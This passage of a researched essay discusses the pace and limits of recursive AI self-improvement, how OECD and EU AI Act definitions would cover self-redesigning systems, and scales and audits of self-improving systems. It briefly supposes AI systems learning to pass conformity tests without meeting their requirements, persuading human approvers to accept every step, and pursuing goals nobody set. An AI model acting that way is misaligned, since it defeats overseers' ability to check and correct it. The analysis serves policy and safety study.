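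Interconnects applies the same reasoning to AI agents. A researcher with three or four agents working on different parts of a problem gets a lot more done. Some researchers can make good use of thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas, so additional agents increasingly repeat one another's work. The essay calls the result "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development, but each addition of agents and computing power achieves less, and progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential.

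A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The share of work that AI can't do could also shrink. In the 19-day project, the 10 days of human work take up more than half the time, so the company has a strong reason to automate that work next. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of pressure wherever people become the bottleneck. If AI could also do half of those 10 days' work instantly, the maximum speed-up would rise from ten times to twenty.

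Amdahl's law therefore limits what a company can gain from a given degree of automation, but it doesn't show that automation will stop at that level. AI could also take over thinking up tasks for other agents, though Interconnects expects that models would soon run out of good ones too.

### Computing power and data

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computers as well as people. If a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a week, having ten times as many AI researchers will still give it only 100 results a week. The researchers can choose and design the experiments more carefully, but much of the extra effort is wasted. According to Interconnects, the early gains from AI agents have come from small optimisations that use less than a million dollars' worth of computing a day. The essay says companies are unlikely to give AI billions of dollars of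 computing power to run experiments from start to finish. Executives will keep deciding which projects get the computers, however good the models are.

Better algorithms can partly substitute for more hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about three each year. A company that can run 100 experiments a week could, after a year, run about 300 a week on the same machines. Hardware also gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, so the same budget for new machines would then buy about 4.5 times as many experiments.

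More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments only if the experiments stay the same size. Some ideas help small models but not large ones, so developers eventually have to test ideas on models close in size to their best. If those models grow as fast as efficiency improves, the company can run no more full-scale tests than before. Progress in algorithms then helps with early exploration but doesn't speed up the last and most expensive step.

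Data can run short in a similar way. Developers have trained language models mostly on text that people wrote, and people don't write much faster when AI improves. Bostrom suggested that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing a collection like the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library's knowledge and hasn't become superintelligent from it.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around the data shortage by training AI on data it generates by acting in simulations and in the real world. But AI still has to wait for answers that can only come from the outside world.

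### Waiting for the outside world

Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. AI might design much better drugs, but finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over a decade would still take years.

Developing a product also requires learning from its use in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars. Developers have to let the cars drive on real roads and learn from the problems that come up. That takes time, and people may be reluctant to serve as test subjects.

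Social change can be slower still. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. Electric power is easy to move around, so the large gains came from rebuilding the whole factory around the assembly line, with new ways of hiring and training workers. Narayanan says this took 40 years. He and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, and predicted in a 2025 essay that the transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

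The case for this view doesn't depend on AI being weak. Some people adopted it in 2025 because GPT-5 had disappointed them, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this strange, since one product is very little evidence about the path of a technology. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

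Slow trials and slow adoption are good reasons to expect AI's effects on medicine or manufacturing to lag well behind its abilities, but much weaker reasons to expect AI research itself to stay slow. A company can often test a new training algorithm on its own computers in days, without any change at a hospital or factory. Slow adoption can still hold back research indirectly, because AI companies need paying customers or patient investors to fund more hardware.

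### Choosing the problems and judging the results

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, thinks people are still essential both for choosing what the AI should improve and for checking the result. In the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026), Yang says that a truly autonomous system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal down into smaller tasks by itself. People still choose which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang considers verification the bigger gap, because an AI that can't tell whether its latest change was good may get stuck after a single round.

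Unreliable AI needs more checking. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks is very useful if it always succeeds at the same 70%, because people can give it those tasks and do the rest themselves. If it fails at random, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

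Even a reliable measurement may measure the wrong thing. Interconnects accepts that agents are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. But the model with the better number isn't always more useful to people, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Narayanan says that an AI that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work is just "glorified hyperparameter search", an automatic tuning of settings that engineers have used for years. To replace human researchers, it would have to match the creativity of a worldwide community of hundreds of thousands of people. He expects AI to become much better at making models faster and cheaper, which is easy to measure, but not at creative work, which nobody knows how to test.

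In July 2026 Narayanan also thought that language models were nowhere near the great leaps of human science, which already looks too pessimistic. As Genewein and colleagues note, AI from both OpenAI and Anthropic has since produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Proofs can be checked step by step, so these results aren't evidence of how good AI is at work that nobody can check. But it is hard to maintain that AI lacks creativity where checking is possible, and much of AI research can be checked.

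Others expect the remaining human steps to disappear. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a model could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two. Clark expects this to happen first with smaller models, because the best ones cost far more and take many people working very hard. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whose start-up is trying to build self-improving AI, told Schlak that the chance of success is about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Although Clune has a commercial reason to be optimistic, he expects people to remain in charge for at least the next two years.

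### What Narayanan now concedes

Narayanan previously said that he and Kapoor didn't expect recursive self-improvement to be "an exception to these patterns" of slow adoption, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. In the 2026 keynote, he says instead that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He now thinks companies can achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory.

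He still denies that AGI or superintelligence would automatically follow. Some problems have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. The weather is chaotic, for instance, so nobody will ever forecast it precisely a year ahead. He also argues that people's performance depends mostly on their knowledge and tools, including AI. As AI improves, the people who use it perform better too, and an AI working alone would have to outperform them.

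People who use AI may not stay ahead of AI working alone. In chess, for example, the strongest programs no longer gain much from human help. Narayanan accepts that keeping people in charge is partly a political choice and will take hard work. He thinks a future in which AI owned and ran companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended, and he wants governments to prevent it.

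## How the OECD and the EU draft define AI

Before a government can keep people in charge of AI, as Narayanan wants, it has to decide which products its rules will cover, and official definitions of AI serve that purpose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. It is a recommendation, so governments can choose whether to follow it. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed a regulation that would bind any company selling AI in the EU. Both definitions have since changed. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU draft became the AI Act in 2024.

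None of the four versions mentions human-level ability. They set only a lower limit, which is how simple a program can be and still count as AI, whereas a definition of AGI has to specify how capable a system must be to count as general.

### What the definitions are for

In its explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) says its definition is meant to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its own recommendation. It also hopes that governments will copy the wording, because a shared definition would help rules in different countries work together.

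The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first issued in February and formally adopted in July, explain that the EU's AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition. Most of those systems still face no requirements, because the Act regulates them according to how people use them. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, and requires disclosure in a few other cases. For example, a company has many duties if its software ranks job applicants but hardly any if it ranks holiday photos.

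This design makes it cheap to define AI broadly, since including a harmless product costs its maker very little. A definition that is too narrow does more damage, because a product outside it escapes even the bans. Neither the definition nor the sorting by use depends on how a system compares with people. (The final Act also has a separate category for general-purpose AI models.)

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 draft promised a "single future-proof definition of AI", but the law's negotiators did not keep that definition.

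### The four texts compared

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, since updated) contains its current definition of AI. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) reproduces the Commission's draft definition, and the European Commission's *Article 3* gives the definition in the AI Act.

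| Element | OECD 2019 | EU draft 2021 | OECD 2023 | AI Act 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "software" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Listed techniques | None | Three groups, in Annex I | None | None in the definition |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Inference | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "infers, from the input it receives" | "infers, from the input it receives" |
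| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| What the outputs affect | "real or virtual environments" | "the environments they interact with" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "varying levels" | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | "varying levels" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it |

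The draft's Annex I listed these techniques, and a program had to use at least one of them:

- Machine learning, including deep learning.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists).
- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The OECD's 2023 definition and the EU AI Act's 2024 definition are nearly identical. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. The Act includes autonomy in the definition itself, and the European Commission treats at least a little autonomy as a necessary condition. Under the Act, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness but does not have to.

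### Why the wording changed

The draft definition was too broad. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures uses a statistical approach, so it could have counted as AI under Annex I. In November 2021, Slovenia proposed a replacement while chairing the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Under the new definition, an AI system would have to infer how to achieve its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council said the purpose was to exclude traditional software that people don't normally consider AI. The OECD added inference to its own definition two years later.

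The draft also covered too little. Italy pointed out in its comments, in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that some AI isn't software. A specialised chip can carry out face recognition entirely in its circuits, so a law about software might not cover it. Slovenia's version replaced "software" with "a system".

The European Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it adopted its own amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its definition, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, does not list techniques or require humans to define the objectives, which can be "explicit or implicit".

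The OECD adopted the same phrase on 8 November 2023. Karathanasis (2023) compared the two texts and found them closely aligned, except that the OECD's new version also had the words "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". The OECD said the revision was a chance to bring its definition into line with rules under negotiation elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan.

It also gave technical reasons for each edit:

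- **Objectives.** A self-driving car may follow traffic rules that its programmers wrote, without any representation of the goal behind them, which is to protect lives. The objectives of a language model such as ChatGPT come partly from imitating human text and partly from training on people's feedback, so no programmer writes them down.
- **Content.** The new word makes it clear that the recommendation applies to systems that generate text, images or video. The OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so the 2019 text arguably covered it already.
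- **Adaptiveness.** Some systems keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user.
- **Physical environments.** The 2019 text contrasted "real" with "virtual" environments, which wrongly implied that virtual ones aren't real.

The EU then adopted most of the OECD's revised wording. According to Recital 12 of the Act (a recital is an introductory passage explaining a law's provisions), the definition should closely follow the work of international organisations and be flexible enough for rapid technological change (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 12*). The definition has applied since 2 February 2025.

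### Where ordinary software ends

Because the definition doesn't list techniques, it relies on inference to separate AI from other software. Recital 12 says the definition should not cover systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission applies this test to many examples. It counts a spam filter that has learned from labelled emails as AI, but not a database that finds every customer who bought a product last month, because the database only carries out instructions.

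The cases in between are harder to classify. The guidelines exclude a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average because its performance is so basic, even though it may technically use machine learning. They also exclude machine learning that merely speeds up established calculations, such as the simulation of clouds in a weather forecast. Under the guidelines, many years of use is one sign that a system does only basic data processing. Taken literally, this would mean that a technique could stop counting as AI once people had used it for long enough.

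The line between AI and other software is uncertain, as chess programs show. The guidelines exclude, for example, a program that searches possible moves with the minimax method, which assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions by fixed rules. Deep Blue worked in much the same way, so the standard example of narrow AI may not be AI under EU law. Yet elsewhere the guidelines list search methods among the techniques that make a system AI. An OECD article treats Deep Blue as an AI system and attributes its good moves to its "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories".

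The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle such cases. But they show that the definition sets a minimum level of ability for a system to count as AI, and no maximum.

### A chatbot and a human-level system

A chatbot meets all four definitions because it is software built by machine learning and it produces text. It qualifies even if it waits for a person to type something, because the European Commission considers a system autonomous enough if it generates an output that nobody has specified exactly. It also qualifies whether or not it learns from the conversation.

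Only the phrase "human-defined objectives" in the two older texts causes difficulty. Engineers choose how to train a chatbot and what product to make from it, but they don't write out its objectives in full. A court would very probably have accepted the training goals as human-defined. Still, the OECD thought the point worth clarifying, using ChatGPT as an example.

A system that matched humans at all tasks would meet the current definitions, and so would a superintelligence, because both would be machines that infer how to generate outputs. Legally, they would be in the same class as the spam filter, and their treatment would depend on the next step, in which the Act sorts systems by use.

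That step suits narrow AI much better than general-purpose AI, because the Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider (roughly, the company that develops or sells it) has in mind. A program that screens job applicants has one obvious purpose, but a system that can do any job has no particular purpose, and its provider may not know what customers will do with it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and AI agents can be harder to discern.

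Under Slovenia's 2021 proposal, general-purpose AI systems were treated as having no intended purpose, and putting one on the market would not by itself have made it subject to the law. A customer who used such a system for a regulated purpose would have become its provider and taken on the duties. The developer of an AGI could therefore have released it without any obligations under the regulation, even though the system met the definition of AI. The final Act instead puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

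### A system that redesigns itself

The current definitions don't distinguish a small adjustment from a complete redesign. A system that rewrote its own code every night while in use would count as adaptive, since recital 12 describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities" that allow a system to change while in use. Voice recognition that adjusts to an accent is adaptive too. Because adaptiveness is optional, neither kind of change affects whether a system counts as AI. Each nightly version would meet the definitions because it infers outputs from inputs.

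The OECD and the EU both divide a system's life into a building phase and a use phase. According to the OECD, what AI researchers recognise as intelligence arises in the building phase, and users see only the result. In older systems, human engineers supplied part of that intelligence by writing down the knowledge the system would need. A system that redesigned itself would take over the engineers' work and do it while in use. The definition would still cover such a system, because the European Commission doesn't require every element to be present in both phases. But a regulator could no longer tell from the phases who had done the building.

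Most of the self-improvement that researchers discuss wouldn't require a system to change after deployment. In the growth models, AI systems working as researchers inside a company design and train the next model, which is a separate system. All of these systems may therefore lack adaptiveness in the legal sense.

The law also covers little of what happens inside a laboratory. Slovenia's proposal exempted systems that exist only for scientific research, along with any research that doesn't lead to a product, and the final Act has similar exemptions. Several rounds of improvement could therefore take place before the rules on AI systems applied to any of the results.

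### Goals that no person set

The OECD's 2019 definition and the EU draft both describe a system that can produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read strictly, both would exclude an AI that chose its own goals. That would be a strange result, because the law would stop covering a system at the moment people lost control of it.

The gap is narrower than it looks, because both definitions require only that a system "can" pursue human-defined objectives. A system that sets its own goals can usually also pursue a goal that someone gives it, which would be enough. An AI agent that breaks a task into smaller tasks and chooses some of them itself still has a human-defined objective for the overall task. Even an AI that ignored its users would have started from a training objective that engineers chose. Only a system with no human-defined objective in its history, such as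 one that another AI had designed for its own purposes, would clearly fall outside both definitions.

Slovenia's revision would have made the strict reading easier to support, because its definition dropped "can" and required that a system "infers how to achieve" human-defined objectives. However, the accompanying recital still referred to an ability to do so.

The 2023 and 2024 wording closes the gap by no longer requiring people to define a system's objectives. Objectives can be explicit or implicit and can come from any source, so a system that developed goals nobody wanted would still count as an AI system. The OECD specifically includes systems "capable of learning new objectives", and the European Commission adds that implicit objectives can arise from training data or from a system's interaction with its environment.

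But a system's risk class still depends on what people intend it to be used for. The guidelines distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal, from its intended purpose, which the provider determines. If a company sells an AI agent for booking travel and the agent starts to pursue a goal of its own, the definition still covers the agent, but its risk class is based on travel booking unless someone changes its purpose. Regulators would have to deal with its behaviour through other rules, such as those on incidents and monitoring after sale.

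The OECD says that in May 2024 it left its definition unchanged but added to its principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This principle applies regardless of where the behaviour came from, but it is only a recommendation.

### Techniques that no person listed

If AI takes over AI research, it may invent new methods, many of which Annex I would have covered. The annex's first group included machine learning using "a wide variety of methods", so a new way of training a neural network would qualify whether a person or an AI invented it.

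Read literally, the EU draft might not have counted software as AI if it was made by a completely different kind of method from those it listed. One example is a whole brain emulation, which Bostrom uses to illustrate speed superintelligence. Its makers would have copied a brain rather than trained the software on data or written down rules for it, and it isn't obviously a statistical or search method either.

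The draft allowed the Commission to update the list without a new law, but Article 4 limited updates to techniques with characteristics "similar to" those already listed. The Commission could have added a technique closely related to deep learning, but probably not one unlike anything in the annex, which is where the list would most need updating. Slovenia's version would also have required the Commission to consider changes every 24 months, which is slow if AI research accelerates as Chan and colleagues describe.

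The AI Act does not list qualifying methods, so a new method counts if it lets a system infer how to generate outputs. Recital 12 gives machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as examples, and the European Commission builds much of its guidance around those two groups, but a court could accept others.

The exclusion for software whose rules come solely from natural persons still assumes that people write ordinary software. That was a natural way to describe such software when people wrote all of it, but AI models now write some of it too. If a chatbot writes a short program that sorts invoices by date, the program's rules don't come solely from natural persons, so the exclusion doesn't literally apply. The program probably still isn't an AI system, because it doesn't infer anything, but a test based on who wrote the rules will get less useful as AI writes more of them.

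### Learning after sale

The draft came closest to addressing self-improvement in Article 43(4), which concerned high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. The draft required providers to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements, before selling a high-risk system. The system needed a new assessment after any "substantial modification", defined as a change that affects its compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

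A system that keeps learning changes all the time, so under this rule alone it might need constant reassessment. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The final Act kept the rule. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that a system may automatically adapt how it carries out its functions if the provider settled the changes in advance and the assessment covered them.

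Medical devices are an obvious use for this exception. *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds that the combined requirements of the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules are unclear for devices that continue to learn. Suppose a program looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its maker documents that it will adjust to each hospital's cameras, that its accuracy will stay above a stated level, and that its basic design won't change. Adjustments within those limits need no new assessment. If the program also began to diagnose eye disease, its purpose would have changed and the exception wouldn't apply.

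This arrangement assumes that a human engineer understands the system well enough to describe its future changes. That is realistic for a program that adjusts a few settings, but much less so for one that redesigns itself. The point of letting an AI do the redesigning is that it may find improvements its makers hadn't thought of and so couldn't have listed in the technical documentation.

Recital 128 requires the provider to have determined the changes themselves in advance, so it isn't enough to document that the system may alter anything about itself as long as the new version passes certain tests. If it were, the exception would cover almost any redesign, and the protection would be only as good as the tests. People would also need a way to know that the system hadn't learned to pass the tests without meeting the requirements behind them.

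On the stricter reading, every redesign that might affect compliance would need a new assessment before the system could go back into use. The law would then slow the loop by adding to the time each round of improvement takes, which was Ord's limit on an intelligence explosion. The delay might be short, because providers carry out many of these assessments themselves. It would also affect only high-risk systems on the market, not research models in a laboratory.

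The Act also does not provide for an AI to be the responsible party. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body. CERRE notes that third parties can modify a system after sale, and the Act can make them responsible for the result. If a system modified itself, there would be no third party, so responsibility would presumably stay with the original provider, even for changes the provider had not planned or understood.

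That may be the right outcome. The EU's 2024 product liability directive takes a similar approach. It requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer can't avoid liability just because the product learned the dangerous behaviour on its own. But liability leads to compensation after the damage, which a conformity assessment is supposed to prevent.

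### Mahler on the draft and AGI

In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2022), a book chapter written while the EU's AI regulation was still a draft, the legal scholar Tobias Mahler asked whether EU policymaking on AI was relevant to AGI at all, and what regulating AGI in future would mean. The chapter discusses the concern that an AGI could improve itself repeatedly until it became superintelligent, and notes that such a system could hold significant power in society. But Mahler considered these scenarios highly uncertain and controversial, and concluded that regulating existing narrow AI should come first.

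The draft's wording supports a mixed answer to Mahler's first question. An AGI built with known techniques would have been an AI system, so the regulation was relevant in that it would have applied. But the draft attached its duties to particular uses, and Article 43(4) exempted a system's changes to itself from reassessment only if the provider had planned them.

Putting narrow AI first was sensible advice in 2022, because companies were already using AI to screen job applicants and assess borrowers, and nobody had a system close to AGI. The uncertainty that justified this order has since shrunk, now that leading developers say AGI has arrived and the best models are no longer narrow. The final wording would cover an AGI more reliably than the draft did, including one with goals of its own. It does less to address Mahler's other concern, repeated self-improvement. To act on that, a regulator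 would need to know how far people had directed a system's development, but none of the four definitions includes this as a criterion.

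## How much self-direction counts as self-improvement

AI companies disagree about how much people can direct an AI's development before it stops counting as self-improvement. According to the Associated Press story *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, September 2026), some leading companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps make better models. Others reserve the term for AI that does this work fully autonomously.

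Anthropic uses the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet." OpenAI uses the term more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The two companies could both be right about the same software, since parts of a loop can work before the whole loop runs without people. OpenAI also says in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that it wants people to stay in the self-improvement loop. By Anthropic's definition, a loop that depended on those people wouldn't be recursive self-improvement.

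Under the loose definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. But this definition is of little use for tracking how AI development is changing, because it would apply equally to a laboratory where AI wrote a few test scripts and to one where AI did everything.

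*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) defends the strict definition by comparing AI with biology. Biologists have tried for seventy years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, and have produced many of the components but no living thing. Similarly, improving parts of an AI system under human direction is very different from building a process that needs only computers, power and data to keep going. This is a good reason not to infer a complete self-improvement loop from its parts. But the comparison is limited, because a half-automated laboratory can already build better models faster, while half a cell does nothing.

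*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives an intermediate definition, in which the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. An arrangement of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers can meet this definition without any one AI rewriting itself. A growing share of work done by AI isn't enough to show self-improvement, because the extra work may not make the next cycle more productive.

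### Conitzer's borderline cases

Conitzer ran into the problem in October 2026, at an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. A working group there had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members filled a spreadsheet with very different conditions, from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they differed mainly because they imagined different outcomes, but they also had to clarify what they meant by the term. Conitzer describes three unclear cases:

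- People still do some of the steps, but AI does enough of the others to make the whole process much faster. Conitzer thinks this is already true.
- AI does all the work, but people have to keep supplying it with more hardware.
- AI does all the work, but people have to approve the steps it proposes.

Conitzer doesn't rule on any of them. The hardware case looks the easiest to settle. People who supply computers can stop the process by withholding them, but they don't control what the AI does with the computers it has. So the AI is directing its own improvement, even though it isn't self-sufficient.

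When people must approve the AI's proposals, the degree of self-direction depends on how they use that power. If they understand the proposals and reject some of them, they still direct the process. If they accept everything because the AI argues that it is safe, which Conitzer thinks is a real danger, the process runs much as it would without them. The official procedure is the same in both cases, so an outsider would learn more from how often and why the approvers refuse.

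Conitzer also ran a small experiment as an ordinary user, asking an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt with no real detail. When Conitzer asked for a better version, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that had trained it, partly because the AI had so little computing power. An AI can therefore carry out every step of building a model without improving on itself.

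### Three scales

Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement comes from a three-level scale he proposed in 2015, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. A system at Level 1 changes its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, like a computer virus that keeps rewriting itself. Level 2 is weak self-improvement, as in neural architecture search, where a program tries out many network designs and keeps the best but always searches in the same way. Level 3 is strong self-improvement, which Zhang and colleagues say no deployed system has convincingly reached. They place virtually all current systems at Level 2. Yampolskiy's levels don't depend on how much people are involved.

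*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which 35 researchers in China posted in September 2026, puts more weight on who makes the decisions. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes its five levels:

1. AI carries out improvements that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what to learn next.
4. AI decides how to adapt after deployment.
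5. AI redesigns the improvement process itself.

The researchers classified 491 papers on this scale, placing 75.4% (about 370) at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% (about 29) at Level 5. These figures measure what researchers have worked on, not how many systems can keep improving themselves. The paper treats sustained gains over successive generations of models as an unsolved problem.

At Level 5, the top of this scale, systems move from repeated optimisation to improving their ability to improve. People can still set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, control access to computers and veto releases, so this level doesn't require the full autonomy in Anthropic's definition.

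The five levels also combine two different things, how much the AI decides (Levels 1 to 4) and what it can change (Level 5). A system that redesigned its own method of improvement but worked only on tasks people had chosen would reach Level 5 without doing what Level 3 describes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, cites a similar warning against "collapsing independent dimensions into a single autonomy ladder".

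*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats what changes and where the feedback comes from as separate axes. What changes may be a single answer, the model, the harness (the software around the model, including its memory and tools), the environment in which the system practises, or the improver, which is whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. The feedback may come from people, results in the environment such as a program that runs correctly, other AI models acting as judges, or a feedback mechanism that itself changes with experience.

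Their definition of a round of improvement can be written as

$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k, \Phi_k)$$

- X is the thing that changes, in its version at round k.
- Φ (phi) is the feedback.
- I is the improver.

In repeated optimisation, X changes from round to round while I stays the same. In recursive self-improvement, I changes too, and later rounds use the new version. A pianist who practises the same way every day may get better for years. If she also finds a better way to practise, each later hour of practice improves her playing more.

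The two axes are independent. One system might rewrite its own improver while people judge every change. Another might run for months without people but never change how it improves. Only the first would be recursive in Yampolskiy's sense, even though the second is far more autonomous. Much of the disagreement between companies therefore comes from using one term for both axes.

*Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) distinguishes an improver that a fixed procedure revises from one whose revision procedure can also change. Changing that procedure requires another procedure, which may itself be fixed, so the same distinction applies again at each level. In any real system this regress ends at something fixed, so it is more useful to ask which parts are fixed than whether any are.

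### Systems that close part of the loop

Most systems that researchers describe as self-improving use a fixed improvement loop. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 of them and found that 69% rely on a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. These loops make the system better, but in almost every case "nothing improves the loop". Four well-known systems differ in how much of the loop can change.

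The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2023, starts with a short improver program that uses a language model to suggest better versions of another program, scores them and returns the best. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and uses each new version to produce the next. The improvers got better on average with GPT-4 as the language model, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. An improver that can edit its own code therefore also needs a language model good enough to find useful edits.

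The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests whether its changes help instead of proving that they do. It starts with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code around it, called a harness. The agent edits its own harness, and the system tries the new version on programming tasks. An archive keeps a varied set of agents, and later versions can descend from any of them, not only the current best. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, performance rose from 20% to 50%. The language model didn't change, so all of the gain came from changes to the harness.

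SWE-bench measures only how well an agent fixes other people's software. Editing a harness is also a programming task, so an agent that codes better may well be better at improving itself, but its SWE-bench score doesn't measure how much better.

Outside programming, there is less reason to expect an agent that improves at its task to also improve at modifying itself. An agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers, for example, won't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by pairing an agent that does the task with a meta-agent that improves it, and the system can edit both. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) provides a test for any such system, which is whether a change it keeps alters how it produces the next one. A change to the meta-agent in *Hyperagents* passes this test, though the next change could still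 be worse.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves algorithms. Google's Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Google has used it for data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. Since faster training helps Google build the next Gemini, AlphaEvolve helps improve the models it runs on. One early result made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster but shortened the whole training run by only about 1%.

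| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | Goal and test, both from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STOP | The improver program | The language model | A function that scores programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own harness, including how it edits itself | The language model and the rules for choosing parents | Programming benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta-agent | The language model and the outer testing procedure | Tasks with scores |
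| AlphaEvolve | Programs for a chosen problem | The evaluator and the search method | A problem and an automatic evaluator |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the most sophisticated of these systems depend on benchmarks and criteria that people designed. A practical reason they give is that language models often fail to correct their errors when they revise their reasoning without outside feedback, and may do worse than before. Removing people from the process would therefore require finding a source of judgement that works without them, as well as handing over the editing.

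### How good the evidence is

A system that can edit its improver hasn't necessarily improved it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers test the difference. They read 114 studies in full, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and sorted the claims into five kinds:

- Product: the final system is better than the one the researchers started with.
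- Accumulation: performance rises over successive rounds.
- Repeatability: the loop produces gains again when someone reruns it from the start.
- Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one.
- Compounding: the gains in the improver themselves get larger.

The first three can all be true of a loop whose improver never changes. To show an improver gain, researchers need what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. They apply the earlier and later improvers to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results.

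Suppose a coding agent starts at 20% on a benchmark and reaches 50% after many rounds. To run a swap test, researchers would give the original improver and the latest one separate copies of the 20% agent and equal computing power. If the original improver's successor scored 24% and the latest improver's scored 30%, the improver got better. If both successors scored 24%, the test would not show that the improver got better, and the rise to 50% could have come from repeating the same procedure.

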